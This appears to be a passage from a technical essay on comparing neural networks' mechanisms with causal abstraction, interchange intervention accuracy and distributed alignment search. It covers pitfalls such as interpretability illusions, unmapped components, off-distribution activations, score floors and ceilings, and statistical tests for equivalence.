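The result with new names fits Geiger and colleagues' expectation that H predicts behaviour better when its variables correspond to parts the network uses. A contrived map may give perfect control over the inputs used to construct it, but we have little reason to expect it to work on other inputs.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found with linear DAS maps have this predictive value. They wanted to know in advance whether a language model would answer an unfamiliar question correctly. One of their five tasks asks whether a price lies between two bounds, and an unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their most successful method works as follows:

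1. Fit a map on familiar questions that the language model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new question and record its answer.
3. Take the variable's value from that run and insert it into runs on many familiar questions.
4. Check how strongly these runs now favour the answer recorded in step 2.

If the answer carries over, the model has probably handled the new question in its usual way, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. The method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The earlier methods included the model's own confidence and classifiers trained on activations chosen without a causal analysis.

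This shows that a map can carry information beyond the data used to fit it, but not that linear maps are better than non-linear ones, since Huang and colleagues didn't try RevNets. They also made predictions about only one language model at a time. To support a claim of equivalence, an experimenter could use both networks' maps to predict which new inputs the networks will answer differently, then check the predictions.

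### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to keep the theorem from applying is to allow only linear maps. These cannot send each mixed vector to an arbitrary destination, and they cannot turn M* into M. But this restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, meaning that each variable has its own set of directions in activation space.

Considerable evidence supports this assumption. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Some apparent counterexamples are also compatible with the assumption. For instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. One group found a non-linear encoding of the board in a model trained on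 the game Othello, but another group later found a linear one by labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude encodes the position. If the same symbol occurs at two positions, both occurrences are stored along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. A test with linear maps would therefore report a difference between such a network and one that stores its variables in separate directions, even if both compute the same variables in the same order.

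A milder version of this may have happened with Grant and colleagues' GRUs. On one version of the counting task, the GRUs matched the counter only after the researchers replaced the orthogonal map with a more flexible linear one. Whether two networks match can therefore depend even on which kind of linear map researchers use.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues fitted rotations to untrained networks on the equality task. The rotations could not raise IIA in small networks, but they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wide layer has so many random directions that some happen to have useful effects.

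Also, the restriction limits only the change of coordinates in an alignment map, not the rule that reads a variable's value from those coordinates. The copying network matches "both equalities" with no change of coordinates, because the reading rule does the comparing. DAS checks only the final outputs, so it never specifies this rule.

### Keeping variables in separate blocks

One can ask which coordinates a map mixes, rather than how far it bends the space of activations. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study networks in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. Separately trained networks may use different coordinates inside corresponding blocks and may arrange the blocks differently. The question is which of these differences preserve the causal interpretation.

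They proved that any invertible change within a block is always safe, however non-linear it is. Reordering the coordinates is also always safe, as long as the assignment of coordinates to variables moves with them, and so is any combination of these two changes. Any other invertible change destroys at least one constructive abstraction that someone could have built on the same blocks.

The step from M to M* is outside the safe class, because D₂ = eq(B₁, B₂) mixes two blocks. Zaghw and colleagues analyse a nearly identical recoding, which replaces the first of two binary variables with a bit recording whether they differ. An experimenter who could set the first variable to 0 directly in the old coordinates must copy the second coordinate into the first in the new ones, so the intervention's effect depends on the current state. The exact condition still holds if one translates the interventions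 this way, but the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

However, mixing blocks isn't always harmful. Suppose a block contains two bits, and H records only whether they differ. If a recoding flips both bits whenever some bit in another block is 1, it mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether the two bits differ. An experimenter who finds that the recoding between two networks mixes blocks has reason to look more closely but cannot yet conclude that the networks differ.

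Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well. They then designed edits to single blocks of the reference autoencoder and transferred them to these four, using a fitted linear map plus a constant for each block. The edited outputs had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions.

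These conditions were favourable because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to work out which block stood for which concept. The theorem also takes the blocks as given. In a trained language model, an experimenter has to find them first, and a very flexible map could create blocks that the model doesn't use.

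### Applying the same rules to both networks

A comparison should at least use the same class of maps for both networks, chosen before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise an experimenter could try increasingly flexible maps on the second network until it matched. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a rule by defining a network's representations through linear maps that never lengthen a vector, in either direction. This restriction also prevents a map from magnifying tiny differences like those in the equality network's third layer.

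The same class of alignment maps doesn't give every network the same freedom, though. A rotation of n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable angles, which is 120 for a layer of 16 neurons and 523,776 for a layer of 1,024, so the wider network has more chances of a false match. The class may also suit one network and not the other if they encode their variables differently.

An experimenter can report both networks' scores for a series of increasingly complex maps instead of choosing one class. The trained and untrained versions of Pythia 410M have nearly the same scores with an eight-layer RevNet but very different scores with a linear map, so someone who saw only the RevNet scores would miss the difference.

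Such a series is harder to interpret. If one network matches with a linear map and the other needs a two-layer RevNet, the second may use a different mechanism or may only encode the same variables in a more complex way. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can learn the answer by itself. Researchers proposed penalising complex probes and testing how much a probe could memorise, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question. Even a linear map can have this problem. In some of the Pythia experiments, its IIA was higher than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

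Experimenters can also test both maps on inputs unlike those used to fit them, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names. This is the most direct check for memorisation, but experimenters have to decide how different the inputs should be, because a map that works for new names may still fail for new sentence structures.

A low score on new inputs can also arise either because the map was poor from the start or because the network does not use its usual method on those inputs. Reporting task accuracy next to IIA helps to separate these causes. An experimenter could also keep only the new inputs that both networks answer correctly, but this removes the cases in which only one network succeeds, and those may be the best evidence that the mechanisms differ.

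## What does a high interchange score leave untested?

Suppose the causal model H and both alignment maps are fixed, and two networks each have an IIA of 1.00. Those scores come from swapping one variable at a time and checking only the final output. The two networks can still differ in what happens between the swap and the output, or in how they respond when several variables change at once. They can also differ in the parts of each network its alignment map ignores, and in how they respond to internal values no ordinary input produces.

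### Between the swap and the output

Take a task whose answer is simply a copy of the input bit x. H passes the bit along a chain: U copies x, V copies U, and the output Y copies V. The chain network does the same with two neurons, u and v. The parallel network computes

u = x  v = x  y = u ⊕ v ⊕ x

where ⊕ is XOR, so y is 1 when an odd number of the three terms are 1. On ordinary runs all three are equal and the output is x. The table shows what happens with base 0 and source 1.

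| Swapped variable | Output of H | Chain network | Parallel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U and V together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The single swaps work for every base and source, so both networks score 1.00. Swapping U also changes V in H and in the chain network, but in the parallel network v keeps its base value because it never depended on u. IIA doesn't measure v, so the missing link from u to v doesn't affect the score.

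For this reason, Méloux and colleagues write that even a perfect IIA does not certify a causal abstraction. One of their cases pairs a circuit that adds two-bit numbers with a model that inverts the carry and undoes the inversion in the next step. The model gets every sum right but every carry wrong. That error matters only if someone has specified which state of the circuit counts as a carry. Otherwise it is just a change of labels, whereas no relabelling can repair the parallel network.

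An experimenter can find the missing link with swaps alone. They swap U, record v from that run, and copy the recorded v into a fresh run on the base. The output changes to the source's bit in the chain network but stays at the base's bit in the parallel network.

### Several variables at once

In the last row of the table, the two swaps cancel in the parallel network and the output returns to the base value. If bases and sources are drawn evenly, the chain and parallel networks disagree on half of these joint swaps, although they agree on every single swap. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute, since two variables have 3 possible combinations and ten have 1,023. A random sample of combinations would quickly reveal the difference between these two networks, but it could miss an interaction that appears only when one particular set of variables is swapped together.

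### Parts that the map ignores

Interchange interventions test unmapped components to some extent. Unmapped neurons in the same layer keep their base values during a swap, so if they also carry the swapped variable, they can keep the output closer to its base value. This is why the hand-built equality network scored only 0.69 when the map left out h₂ and h₄. But the experimenter never changes the unmapped neurons directly.

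Méloux and colleagues give an example with a hidden backup path. Suppose two networks copy the input bit to a neuron m and also have two unmapped neurons, a and b, that are equal on every ordinary input. The first network outputs m. The second outputs 1 if m is 1 or if a and b differ. Both have an IIA of 1.00, but if anything changes a alone, the second network outputs 1 whatever the input. An edit to the network, further training or an unfamiliar input could cause such a change. Replacing the values of a and b together with those from a single source input wouldn't reveal this, because they would still be equal.

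However, disturbing every unmapped component would be a mistake. The second hidden layer of the equality network is unmapped, but the first layer affects the output only through it. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), changing g₃ from 0 to 1 changes the output from "different", which is correct, to "same", even though H is an exact abstraction of this network. The experimenter must therefore separate the components that pass on the effects of mapped variables from those that the explanation claims are inert. In a language model, which components belong in each group is itself a hypothesis.

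### An exact abstraction that names the wrong cause

Unmapped components can also make an exact abstraction misleading. For example, a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might copy x₁ to a hidden neuron and from there to the output, and receive only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). H is a chain of three variables, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃. The map assigns x₂ to Y₁, the hidden neuron to Y₂ and the output to Y₃, leaving x₁ unmapped. H then gives the right values on both input pairs and correctly predicts the effect of setting the hidden neuron, but it represents x₂ as the cause of the output when x₂ has no effect in the network.

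On the new input (1, 0), H predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. A second network that copies x₂ instead of x₁ also matches H under the same map. The two networks disagree on every input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

One reply is that any abstraction can fail on new inputs. For any network that matches H on some set of inputs, one can construct another that behaves identically on that set and differently on one extra input. Every causal explanation therefore needs an assumption about the inputs, and a careful researcher states it. In this case the assumption is "x₁ = x₂". Explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs can still be useful, since networks often learn shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they receive.

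The counter-reply is that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation, because x₂ doesn't produce the output even when the two inputs are equal. In a comparison, the stated condition would be the same for both networks, so it would not show that they use different inputs. Changing x₁, which the map ignores, would show this, but only by creating a pair of inputs that never occurs.

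### Values that no input produces

Suppose two networks each have a neuron m that is 0 when the input bit is 0 and 2 when the input bit is 1. The first network outputs 1 if m is at least 2, and the second outputs 1 if m is at least 1. Interchange interventions only copy a 0 or a 2, so the networks agree on every swap and get the same score. But if m is set to 1 by hand, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Researchers who steer networks by adding vectors to their activations routinely produce such in-between values, and the same vector could change one network's answer and not the other's.

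### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues designed a measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), to cover these gaps. One of its two versions works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many variables of H to set, which ones, and to which values in their full range.
2. For each variable, choose a network state that the map reads as the chosen value.
3. In some trials, also overwrite the components that the explanation calls inert. Continuous components receive Gaussian noise, whole numbers shift by −1, 0 or 1, and true-or-false components get a random value.
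4. Run H and the network, translate the network's result into the terms of H, and measure the distance between the two. The result can include intermediate variables.
5. Average the distance over all trials.

H has no counterpart to the third step, so if the disturbance changes the network's result, the error rises.

They tested CAE and more than thirty other metrics on ten simulated systems with known correct explanations. The systems included a gas described by the gas laws, predators and prey, heat flow, a gene network, electronic circuits, the 6502 microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they also prepared broken versions of the explanation or of the system itself, for example by reversing the comparison in the sorting program or fixing one bit of the processor's accumulator at 0. Metrics based on prediction error, sensitivity to inputs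 or information content did not reliably separate the correct cases from the broken ones, but causal metrics did much better.

Six smaller experiments each isolated one kind of failure. The table gives the reported results.

| What is wrong | IIA | CAE without step 3 | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ignored resource changes the final number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| An ignored backup path can set the output | missed | missed | detected |
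| H has a wrong intermediate value and corrects for it later | missed | detected | detected |
| H has a chain, but the network computes the output directly from the input | detected | detected | detected |
| H has a wrong threshold, visible only at a value no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| H computes the output directly from the input, but the network has a chain | missed | detected | detected |

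When worked out by hand, the usual definition of IIA also catches two of the six failures, but not the same two. It should catch the last one, because swapping the intermediate variable changes the network's output but not H's. It should miss the fifth, because a swap only copies values that inputs produce. Méloux and colleagues add random noise to every variable, which may have produced a value that no input does. The finding that IIA misses most of these failures is therefore more reliable than the list of which ones it misses.

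The benchmark also provides less evidence for the third step than its size suggests. In at least eight of the ten systems, every component was either mapped or exempt, so there was nothing to disturb. The step proved useful mainly in the first two small experiments. In the fifth, it was a drawback because the disturbance sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation too.

The only neural network in the benchmark was the compiled transformer, which was not trained. Applying CAE to a trained network requires a rule for reading each variable's value and a way to find states with a given value, and DAS supplies neither. Méloux and colleagues also state that CAE takes the map as given, so it doesn't rule out contrived maps that are complicated enough to pass.

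### Success through an inactive pathway

A swap can also produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x  h₂ = 0  h₃ = x  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁, so h₁ is "disconnected". The output would change if h₂ did, but h₂ is always 0, so h₂ is "dormant". With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal swap uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

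Suppose a second network is identical except that the output gives h₂ a weight of 0. The two networks behave the same on every input. Swapping h₃ works in both, but the diagonal swap works only in the first. Whether the networks look the same therefore depends on which direction the experimenter's map uses, and any difference comes from a neuron that neither network uses. A dormant route can also make two networks seem to store a variable in the same layer when only one of them stores it there.

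Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 on indirect-object identification, the naming task from the Pythia experiments. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer, a feedforward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their results. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

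| Swapped part | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion that relied on a dormant pathway, and that the direction in the residual stream was faithful to the model's computation.

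The developers of DAS disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that flipping 4.2% of answers is a failure to find the variable, so there is no success to call an illusion. It added that halving a tiny preference, say from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect this large would together flip the answer.

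Wu and colleagues also applied the test for illusions to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues call the faithful direction in the small network. They split it into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while swapping all of h₃ moves it to 5. Since the second part alone keeps 20% of the effect, the test would reject h₃ as well.

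That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1, and with that rescaling the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the diagonal keeps its full effect with rescaling and 40% without it, which is more than h₃ keeps without it. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components.

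The wider disagreement is about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation can have a disconnected part. They would regard a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure, not as an illusion. They also criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which only requires finding a direction that returns the source's answer.

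In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure the effect without settling that question. They compare each learned swap with copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. Across six small language models, swapping along directions found by DAS moved the output significantly further than copying the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect but the learned swap did, although most of these effects were small.

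One part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the whole state's effect. When one part's effect is larger than the total, the rest must push the output in the opposite direction. The usual training objective of DAS rewards a larger effect, so it favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to reproduce the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

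For a comparison of two networks, this means measuring each learned effect against the whole-state effect in the same network. A score from a place where the whole state has no effect is poor evidence that the network uses that place. IIA can hide a learned effect that is larger than the whole-state effect, because pushing the output further after the answer has flipped doesn't raise the score. Comparing effect sizes can also miss an illusion. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state. A larger effect doesn't prove an illusion either, since the residual-stream direction that they accept as faithful also has a larger effect than the whole state.

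### Activations outside the normal range

Copying ordinary values from one activation into another can produce a combination that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. They proved that some swap always produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates. They also measured shifts away from natural activations with three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

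Such shifts are harmless for many purposes if the later layers are unaffected by them. Grant and colleagues show how they can mislead in a small network that separates class A from class B. One of its neurons is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation changes the output to A, but for one of the two B inputs, this intervention works only because it activates that neuron. A second network without the neuron would give the same outputs on all natural inputs, yet the intervention would fail on that B input.

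The effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a later layer adds a number that depends on the context. When this number is low, the altered activation gives the intended answer, A, but at 0.9 it gives a third answer, C, which natural activations would not produce at that value. Two networks could therefore agree on interventions in every tested context and disagree in an untested one.

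CAE deliberately uses unusual states, whereas Grant and colleagues try to avoid them. Swapped activations should stay close to natural ones if the claim is that two networks compute the same way on ordinary inputs. A claim that the networks will respond alike to steering or editing also requires tests on unusual states.

Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a replication of the Alpaca price experiment, a small weight on this term reduced the shift from natural activations without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, they trained maps with this term alone, and the shift fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 0.99. These maps also transferred better to classes not used in fitting, and across all the maps, a larger shift correlated with worse transfer.

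Silent neurons may become active even when the shift is smaller, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. An experimenter comparing two networks can still report the size of the shift for each. If only one network's swaps stay near its natural activations, equal scores are weaker evidence that the two compute the same way on ordinary inputs.

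## What score should count as a match?

No single threshold suits every experiment, because IIA depends on which interventions the experimenter draws. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its second hidden layer had 512 units, and the high-level model was a smaller network that kept the 256 units whose activity varied most. Each intervention swapped a random selection of those 256 units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being selected, the IIA was 0.990. At 50%, it was 0.689. With a threshold of 0.90, the smaller network would count as a match in the first case but not in the second, although only the sampling rule had changed.

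An experimenter can instead work out a threshold for the case at hand, starting with the score that a worthless alignment would reach.

### Interventions that do nothing

Suppose the experimenter draws objects for the hierarchical equality task at random from nine kinds. One pair in nine is then equal, so base and source have the same value of B₁ in about 80% of cases, since (1/9)² + (8/9)² ≈ 0.80. In those cases, swapping B₁ should not change the answer. If the network solves the task, an alignment that assigns B₁ to neurons with no effect on the output therefore scores 0.80.

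An IIA of 0.90 on such interventions is weak evidence. It could come from a perfect score on the 80% of swaps that should change nothing and a score of 0.50, no better than chance, on the 20% that should change the answer.

One remedy is to choose sources so that B₁ differs from the base half the time, which lowers the do-nothing score to 0.50. But copying the entire layer from the source is another shortcut. It always produces the source's answer, which matches H's prediction whenever base and source have the same B₂, as they still do in 80% of cases. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* calls replacing the whole vector a rather crude baseline, because one vector probably carries many variables.

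Balancing B₂ as well lowers both shortcuts' scores to 0.50. Swaps are most informative when both equalities differ between the base and the source. For example, the base (A, A, B, B) and the source (A, B, C, D) both have the answer "same", but after a swap of B₁, H predicts "different". Doing nothing and copying everything both give "same", so both shortcuts fail.

The experimenter can also keep the original mix and report two scores, one for swaps that should change the answer and one for swaps that should not. An alignment whose swaps have no effect then scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. These scores are easier to compare across experiments than a pooled score, because they don't depend on how often each kind of swap occurs.

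### Other floors

A fitted alignment map can beat the do-nothing score without finding any real structure. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on an untrained version of LLaMA, the language model from which Alpaca was made. This untrained model got almost none of the price questions right, yet its alignments scored between 0 and 0.69, while always guessing the most frequent answer scored 0.66. The alignments' scores dropped to 0 when they changed the price range, added irrelevant text or changed the answer words. In Alpaca, an alignment fitted to one price range scored 0.95 on another, and irrelevant text lowered IIA only slightly.

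The floor, meaning the score untrained networks reach, has to be measured with the same class of maps as the trained network's score. RevNet maps scored above 0.80 on untrained equality networks, so a score of 0.85 for a trained network under such a map would be little evidence of a match. If untrained networks score close to 1, no threshold can separate them from trained ones, and the experimenter needs a simpler class of maps.

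The untrained network's score also has to come from the same amount of searching as the trained network's. Wu and colleagues report the best of three runs for each alignment, and the best of several runs tends to be higher than a typical one even when there is nothing to find. An experimenter who does this should also take the best of three runs on the untrained network. Sutter and colleagues report both the best and the average of ten runs for the equality task, with a 95% confidence interval for the average.

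Another floor is the score on a task that the network cannot have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced such control tasks for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

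| Probe and layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first two rows have almost the same accuracy but provide very different evidence about ELMo. The last two rows are more relevant to comparing networks. Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may simply make it easier to identify the word. A small difference in IIA between two networks could have a similar cause.

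In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted control tasks to interventions, using 29 linguistic tasks and Pythia language models. In one task, a swap should make the model continue a sentence with "she" instead of "he". In the control version, the required words were "give" and "dog", which are unrelated to gender. They measured how far each swap shifted the odds from the base's answer to the source's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. In the largest model, directions found by DAS had an average effect of 9.95, against 3.42 for directions found by linear probes. Subtracting the effect on the control task left 2.48 for DAS and 3.79 for the probes. Much of the apparent advantage of DAS came from its ability to produce whatever output its training rewarded.

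*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because pure memorisation is the best way to solve a random-tag task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one tag in the control task. A probe that fails the control may therefore be bad at memorising but still able to learn the real task by itself. This objection applies less to Arora and colleagues' version, which keeps the two groups of sentences and changes only the answers. That version may be too strict, though, because a swap could carry real information about gender and still push the output towards "dog" or "give".

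The last floor is the best score of a rival causal model whose predicted outputs differ from H's. For Alpaca, the best such rival scored 0.72, slightly above the score of the best alignment in the untrained LLaMA. The experimenter should use whichever floor is highest.

### The network's own accuracy as a ceiling

If H solves the task without errors, the network's task accuracy is a rough ceiling for IIA. A network that answers 85% of ordinary questions correctly, for example, is unlikely to match H on 99% of interventions. If H instead makes the same mistakes as the network, the ceiling is 1.

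Task accuracy is only a rough ceiling on IIA, which sometimes exceeds it. Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of 0.90 for the causal model that checks only the lower bound, although Alpaca's task accuracy was 0.85. They also tested the two-bound model on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, so task accuracy was 0, and the best IIA was 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca processes such questions in its usual way and narrowly misses the right answer. IIA can also exceed task accuracy when a map has partly learned the task, as some maps apparently did for Pythia.

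Some researchers, as in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, to separate failures of the interpretation from failures on the task. For Alpaca, this filtering raised the two-bound model's IIA from 0.86 to 0.88. When comparing two networks, the experimenter should keep the same inputs for both and report how many the filter removed.

With a floor and a ceiling, we can rescale the score:

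rescaled IIA = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A rescaled score of 0 means the result equals the floor, and 1 means it equals task accuracy. Wu and colleagues used this scaling to colour their charts. With a random rotation as the floor, Alpaca's two-bound model scores (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 1.03, and the model that stores the price range as one unit scores (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.48. With a floor of 0.69 for both, the first score would barely change, to 1.06, but the second would fall to 0.19. Rescaled scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the floor is reported with them.

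Rescaling also magnifies sampling error. When the floor and ceiling are 0.16 apart, an uncertainty of 0.02 in IIA becomes 0.125 in the rescaled score.

### Deriving the cut-off from the purpose

The floor and ceiling help to show whether the alignment found anything, but how high the score must be depends on how the experimenter wants to use the match. Suppose they want to use network A's response to an intervention to predict network B's, and can tolerate wrong predictions in a share d of cases. Two networks with error rates e₁ and e₂ against the high-level model H agree on at least 1 − e₁ − e₂ of interventions, so an error rate of at most d/2 for each network is enough.

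| Tolerated disagreement d | IIA needed from each network |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.975 |
| 1% | 0.995 |

The errors don't have to be equal. Scores of 0.99 and 0.96 also guarantee 95% agreement.

This calculation requires the raw IIA. If both networks have a task accuracy and an IIA of 0.85, their rescaled scores are 1, but the guaranteed agreement is only 70%. For networks this inaccurate, no score within the ceiling can guarantee 95% agreement through an error-free H.

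The mix of interventions matters too. Suppose both networks score 0.975 on the unbalanced equality swaps, where only 20% should change the answer. All the errors could fall in that 20%, giving each network a 12.5% error rate there. The guaranteed agreement would be 75% on those swaps, compared with 95% across all swaps. If the experimenter cares about the swaps that should change the answer, the limit of d/2 should apply to them alone.

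### How many interventions to run

A measured IIA is an estimate. If a network matches H on 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn interventions, the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000)

or about 0.88 to 0.92. A network with this result has not clearly passed a threshold of 0.90. The formula assumes independent draws, so 1,000 swaps among the same 50 sentences are worth less than 1,000 swaps among different ones.

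It also assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of interventions beforehand. Asiaee points out that researchers often look at results after 100 or 500 interventions and then decide whether to continue. Anyone who stops as soon as the score looks good will pass too many networks. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks them. The table compares three methods for an IIA of 0.90 after 1,000 interventions. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that each score lies between 0 and 1.

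| Method | 95% interval | Valid under repeated checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.88 to 0.92 | no |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.86 to 0.94 | no |
| Hoeffding-based confidence sequence | 0.81 to 0.99 | yes |

The last interval is so wide because it ignores how much the scores vary. Asiaee also tested a "betting" version that narrows faster when nearly all the scores are the same. For one compressed digit network with an IIA of 0.984, showing that the true value was at least 0.95 took 342 interventions with betting and 9,849 without.

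Searching many layers for the best alignment creates a similar problem, because the best location's score is partly due to luck. The experimenter can choose the location using one set of interventions and score it on another. Alternatively, they can divide the permitted error probability by the number of locations, which makes every interval wider.

If two networks disagree on a share p of interventions, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to 5% at about n = 3/p. The exact number of draws is 299 for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. If 1,000 interventions show no disagreement, we can rule out only disagreement rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

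Méloux and colleagues tested this relationship on small transformers compiled to rank the tokens in a sequence. Their wrong explanation gave the first token the highest rank when it should have had the lowest, so it failed only when the first token was the smallest, which has probability 1/L in a sequence of length L. They predicted that a 95% chance of detection would take about 2.5L interventions, close to the 3L from the rule above, and their measurements for lengths from 2 to 15 followed this trend. The transformer's size made little difference.

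They also found that about 30 interventions detected most of the broken explanations in their benchmark. Thirty interventions are too few to detect subtler differences reliably, because 30 successes in a row rule out only error rates above about 10%.

We also can't use their cut-offs. After normalisation, they expect a good metric to give at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. This doesn't mean that an IIA of 0.90 is a match, because the cut-offs apply to many different error measures, most of which are not shares of mismatched outputs, and come from results on simulated systems, not trained networks. In the ranking example, the wrong explanation fails in 1/15, or 6.7%, of cases for a sequence of 15 tokens. If we applied the 0.10 cut-off to the share of mismatches, this explanation would pass as valid despite its systematic error.

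### Finding no difference is not finding sameness

Suppose network A matches H on 45 of 50 interventions and network B on 43 of 50. The difference in IIA is 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.17. A standard significance test finds no significant difference, but the data are compatible with a gap of 17 percentage points. With fewer interventions, the test is even less likely to detect a real difference between the networks.

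Whether a difference in IIA can be distinguished from zero can depend on the statistical method. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two ways of compressing the digit network differed in IIA by 0.033. That difference could have been zero under a Hoeffding interval of ±0.067, but not under a betting interval of ±0.016.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter sets a margin d beforehand and assumes that the networks disagree on at least a share d of interventions. They reject this assumption and declare a match only if the upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate is below d. A small experiment tends to fail this test because its upper confidence limit is high. Drug regulators similarly require the maker of a generic medicine to show that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original.

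With a margin of 5%, 59 interventions without a disagreement would be enough to judge the networks equivalent at 95% confidence. With 1,000 interventions, the networks could disagree on up to 38 and still pass. The test should use the disagreement rate rather than the difference between the two IIAs, since networks with equal IIAs can fail on different interventions.

Asiaee's method for certifying a score applies the same kind of test to one network and H. It certifies that IIA is at least 0.90 only when the lower confidence limit reaches 0.90. One compressed network with an estimated IIA of 0.929 passed after 1,813 interventions with betting intervals but had not passed after 10,000 with Hoeffding intervals. Failing an equivalence test therefore doesn't prove a difference, because the result may be undecided.

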